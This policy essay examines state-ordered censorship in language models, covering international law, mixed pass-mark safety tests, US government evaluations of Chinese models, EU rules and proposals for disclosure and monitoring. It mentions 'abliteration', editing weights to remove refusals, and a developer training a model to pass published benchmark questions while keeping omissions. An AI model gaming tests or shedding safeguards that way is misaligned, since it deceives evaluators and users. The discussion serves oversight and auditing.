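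The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies in Hong Kong and Macau, although China has not ratified it. Britain and Portugal applied the treaty there before they handed the territories over, and China agreed to keep it in force. A rule that stopped a chatbot in Hong Kong from describing the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989 could therefore breach an obligation that China has accepted, but the same rule in mainland China would not.

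Russia is fully bound by the treaty, so its punishment of accurate statements about Bucha is a clearer breach than anything China does on the mainland. Being bound has made little practical difference, because the Committee can't fine anyone or force a law to change. It can criticise a government and, if that government has agreed to the procedure, consider complaints from individuals. When the United States ratified the treaty, it declared that people can't rely on the treaty's main articles directly in American courts.

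### The argument for sovereignty

Chinese officials defend their controls as "cyber sovereignty". In its strongest form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A people has the right to govern itself, which includes deciding how its media work and what foreign companies may sell.
2. Every state limits some information. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and in 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik.
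3. A few companies in two countries make most of the leading models, and those models reflect the societies that produced them.
4. Unless states step in, those companies will decide how other nations remember their own past.
5. Each state may therefore decide what chatbots tell people on its territory.

The third premise is well supported, since Buyl and colleagues found that models from different regions describe the same politicians differently. A government in Hanoi or Nairobi can reasonably object if a company in California decides how local children learn about a colonial war. China can also correctly point out that treaties bind only the countries that join them.

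These premises would support paying for a national model, demanding that foreign models include local sources, or making companies correct mistakes. They would support removing a documented event only if a people and its government were the same thing. The Chinese government shot some of its own citizens in June 1989, and citizens can't decide whether they want such a government if they aren't allowed to know what it did.

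Germany's ban on Holocaust denial is a poor precedent for removing facts, because Holocaust denial is false. Beijing could make a better case by citing the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik, which removed whole outlets that carried true reports as well as false ones, even though the UN Human Rights Committee says online restrictions should generally target specific content. The main difference is that Europeans can still find the facts, and even the Kremlin's opinions, in many other sources.

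Even if China has authority over language models in its own market, that gives it no say over what a student in Toronto reads. Canada has the same authority over its own market and can ask foreign developers what they have left out of their models.

### Why one pass mark hides what a test measured

Testing a model is expensive, so governments have good reason to share the work. But they can't simply accept each other's certificates, because the Chinese standard counts political speech and dangerous content towards the same 90% pass mark.

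Suppose several countries adopted a similar test with 1,000 questions, 800 about weapons and hacking and 200 about politics and history. An answer fails if it gives dangerous help or contradicts the official account:

| Model | Dangerous answers (of 800) | Forbidden political answers (of 200) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 90% | Pass |
| B | 100 | 0 | 90% | Pass |
| C | 0 | 200 | 80% | Fail |

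Model B passes because its answers always match the official line, even though it helps with one in eight dangerous requests. Model C helps with none of them but fails because its answers about history are always accurate. A foreign regulator who saw only the last column would approve the most dangerous of the three models. Publishing a separate score for each kind of question would solve most of this problem.

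### Recognising tests of physical dangers

Governments could go further and recognise each other's tests of language models, but only for physical dangers. The United States and the European Union already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. No government wants its citizens to make nerve gas, so agreement on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons should be easier than on almost anything else. The tests could also cover attacks on computer systems that run hospitals or power stations.

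There is some precedent for governments testing models together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint examination of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by British and American government testers in July 2026. Britain and the United States, however, are close allies that have long shared secrets. A 2024 statement from the Seoul AI summit, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, mentions compatible methods and jointly written tests, but it only expresses an intention, and China did not sign it.

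An agreement that included China would need several safeguards:

- It should define danger by what an answer contains, such as quantities, working steps or usable code. A category called "terrorism" would let officials count a description of a peaceful Uyghur group as a danger.
- The certificate should identify the exact copy of the model and any filters around it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers ran downloaded weights on their own servers and warned that the company's service might give different results.
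- The test should include harmless questions on nearby subjects, such as how a sect attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing to discuss the history of violence.

The main practical obstacle is secrecy. Good test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous, and governments may not want to share them with a rival. One country could still test another's model with its own questions and disclose only the scores.

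Narrow recognition of this kind looks workable, and it would keep political censorship from counting as safety. But it would also leave testing for omissions to others, and there may be nobody willing to do it. American government testing shows how easily the subject can be left out.

### American tests of Chinese models

By July 2025 the US State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). In its AI Action Plan that month, the White House told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to examine leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

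CAISI published its first results in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The score is the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model goes along with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

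These tests are useful because they covered several languages and included American models for comparison. But the score counts official claims that a model repeats, so it can miss omissions. A model that refused to answer, or that described the spring of 1989 without mentioning the shootings, might score close to zero. A tester would need a checklist of facts to catch either problem.

Later reports no longer tested for official narratives. The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026) covered only ability and cost. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 covered ability, hacking, safeguards and the security of AI agents. The joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

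In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary citing press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. He asked whether it would test for propaganda and censorship in future (Khanna 2026). He also complained about instability at the centre, where one head had lasted four days and another three months. Neither the reports nor the turnover establishes why the measurements disappeared.

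A government is an awkward judge of its rivals' models. When CAISI's DeepSeek results came out, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI must also protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Those aims don't make its numbers wrong, but they give it little reason to look for omissions in American models. Its questions concerned the Chinese government's narratives, so they couldn't have revealed a model that left out something awkward for the US government.

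Other governments test foreign models too. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek "conceals key information" about Estonia's security, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Outsiders can't easily check the service's work, though it may well be right.

### What the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese companies. Developers must publish a summary of their training content. Most must also keep technical documents that describe, among other things, how they filtered their data, and regulators can ask to see them. The Act largely exempts free open-source models from the documentation requirement unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover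 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these duties requires a developer to reveal that a state made it leave something out. A list of sources doesn't show which articles the developer removed from them. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't have to tell them whose model it is. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could therefore read Chinese government narratives without knowing where they came from.

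The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they follow the AI Act. For the most powerful models, it names four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Misleading millions of people about a massacre might count as manipulation if a regulator were willing to argue it, but refusing to discuss the massacre almost certainly wouldn't. Neither the Act nor the code mentions facts that a model withholds on a government's orders.

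### UN texts and the Paris Call

At a Paris summit in February 2025, governments including China's endorsed a statement promising to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, also supports the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that UN members agreed to in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Reporters Without Borders welcomed the phrase in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* but pointed out that the signatories had made no concrete commitments.

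Language about the integrity of information could help a censor. China's technical standard measures accuracy partly by "mainstream perception", so Beijing can claim to be protecting the integrity of information when it removes an account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Neither the summit statement nor the compact has a rule about facts that states require models to withhold. The Human Rights Committee's 2011 general comment is still the most useful UN text on the subject.

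The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) sets out the newest agreement. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States, China and Chinese developers are not among the signatories. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

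The Paris Call concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and does not mention censorship or suppressed facts. Some of its promises could still apply to omissions. Developers agreed to disclose their models' "limitations", which in the ordinary sense of the word include an order to leave out a massacre. The signatories also plan to publish evaluation results in a common format and to set up a public collection of tests, which could easily include a set of history questions.

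In one passage, developers acknowledged the risk of removing safeguards from a model, "including abliteration", which means editing the weights so that the model stops refusing. People use the same technique to remove political refusals from Chinese models. The text also supports open models for research, so it doesn't directly restrict this work. But if a government turned the passage into a ban without separating political refusals from refusals of dangerous requests, it could make repairing a censored model illegal.

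### Six proposals

Since existing texts leave the gap open, any solution has to come from new rules or from new uses of old ones:

| Proposal | Who could enforce it | What it would detect | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of required omissions | Regulators in countries where the model is sold | Written orders and known political tests | Warnings only on foreign models |
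| Limiting an omission to the state that orders it | Regulators in other countries | Filters that operate abroad | Approval of censorship at home |
| Procurement tests | Government buyers | Refusal and reframing on the questions asked | The buyer's own politics |
| Shared benchmarks | Nobody directly | Gaps on listed facts, and changes over time | A one-sided list of questions |
| Access for auditors | Regulators, or customers by contract | Filtered data and internal instructions | Inspection in the service of censorship |
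| Support for many models | Governments that fund them, competition authorities | Nothing by itself | Subsidies for obedience |

#### Public disclosure

Websites can already disclose a legal block by returning error 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", instead of a "page not found" error. A chatbot could likewise name the law that prevents it from answering. This would work well for a court order like Turkey's against Grok.

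A disclosure rule would work less well for China, where no published order names the Tiananmen massacre and a company that released its keyword list might be punished for it. A foreign regulator could instead ask whether a company trained its model to pass a government's political tests, and which ones. That would be easier to answer because the Chinese standard is public, so the company wouldn't be revealing a secret.

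Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the government that requires it. If officials exempted their own informal demands from disclosure, only foreign models would carry warnings, and users would mistake unmarked answers for complete ones.

#### Limiting an omission to one country

In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that European law did not require Google to apply a "right to be forgotten" request in every country. A similar rule for chatbots would limit a state's order to users on its territory. This limit is easy to apply to filters, and testers can easily check it by connecting from several countries, as Ablove and colleagues did.

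A rule against imposing state-mandated omissions on users abroad would be hard to apply to downloadable models, because an omission trained into the weights is present wherever the model is run. The developer would have to make a second version for export. A foreign regulator could keep the original out of shops and offices but could not stop people from downloading it. The rule would also do nothing for people in China, who have the fewest other sources of information. It might make their position worse if governments treated it as international permission to censor at home, or demanded proof of each user's identity and location to apply it.

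#### Procurement tests

Governments can test the models they buy without waiting for a treaty. According to NIST, the parent body of CAISI, CAISI has an agreement to support testing before purchase with the agency that runs USAi, a platform of AI tools for American federal employees. A school authority could test a model before buying it by asking twenty questions about documented events in each language its pupils speak.

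Officials may buy models that flatter them. The American order on "woke AI" shows how a political definition can end up in a contract that also demands historical accuracy. A fair test would cover only documented facts, including some that embarrass the buyer. A French test should cover the Paris police's killing of Algerian demonstrators on 17 October 1961, and an American one should cover US soldiers' massacre of civilians at My Lai in 1968. Officials should publish the questions afterwards so that others can see what they chose.

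#### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark is more useful if someone runs it regularly. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, propose putting political questions to many models every day or week and keeping the answers. They point out that researchers usually can't find out afterwards what a chatbot told people last month. A modest version might look like this:

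50 questions × 10 models × 5 languages × 10 repetitions = 25,000 answers a week

Such a record would give testers the dated answers they need to link an omission to a new rule. A monitor has no power over developers, but bad publicity can matter to a company that sells to newspapers or schools.

A government that helps write the questions could put them only to foreign models, then publish a true list of its rivals' failures that misleads the public about its own country's record. This is a realistic concern because American models' own answers in Chinese are slanted. Every country that contributes questions should therefore have its own developers' models answer the whole set, including questions about its own past. The organisers would also need to keep some questions private, since a developer could train a model to answer the published ones without fixing its other omissions.

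#### Access for auditors

If a developer has filtered an event out of the training data, outside tests can show little more than that the model lacks information about it. An auditor could find out how this happened by reading the filter's keywords and the instructions for human raters. The European Commission can demand documents from companies that do business in Europe, and a large customer could require similar access in a contract. Neither has much power over a developer that only posts its weights online.

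Governments that censor also want the access that auditors would need, and China's inspectors already have some of it. Officials can use it to find facts that a model still reveals and have them removed. Auditors should therefore be independent of the ministries that regulate speech, and they should publish their findings. They would also have to protect their sources, because an employee in Beijing who passed on a list of forbidden topics could go to prison.

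#### Support for many models

The Human Rights Committee asks states to promote a variety of media and prevent any company from dominating them. For chatbots, states could fund computing power and training data, or bring competition cases against companies that shut rivals out. More models would give users alternatives and testers more answers to compare. The DeepSeek offshoot that Albergotti described also shows that new models don't necessarily inherit old omissions.

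However, governments can attach conditions to their support. Russia's AI law offers state support to models that pass a test of "traditional values", so a developer there may gain more by complying than by competing.

Having different companies build models also helps little if they all train on the same censored text. For a language such as Uyghur, a government could probably do more good by paying to digitise and translate independent books, newspapers and witness accounts for every developer to use than by funding another model.
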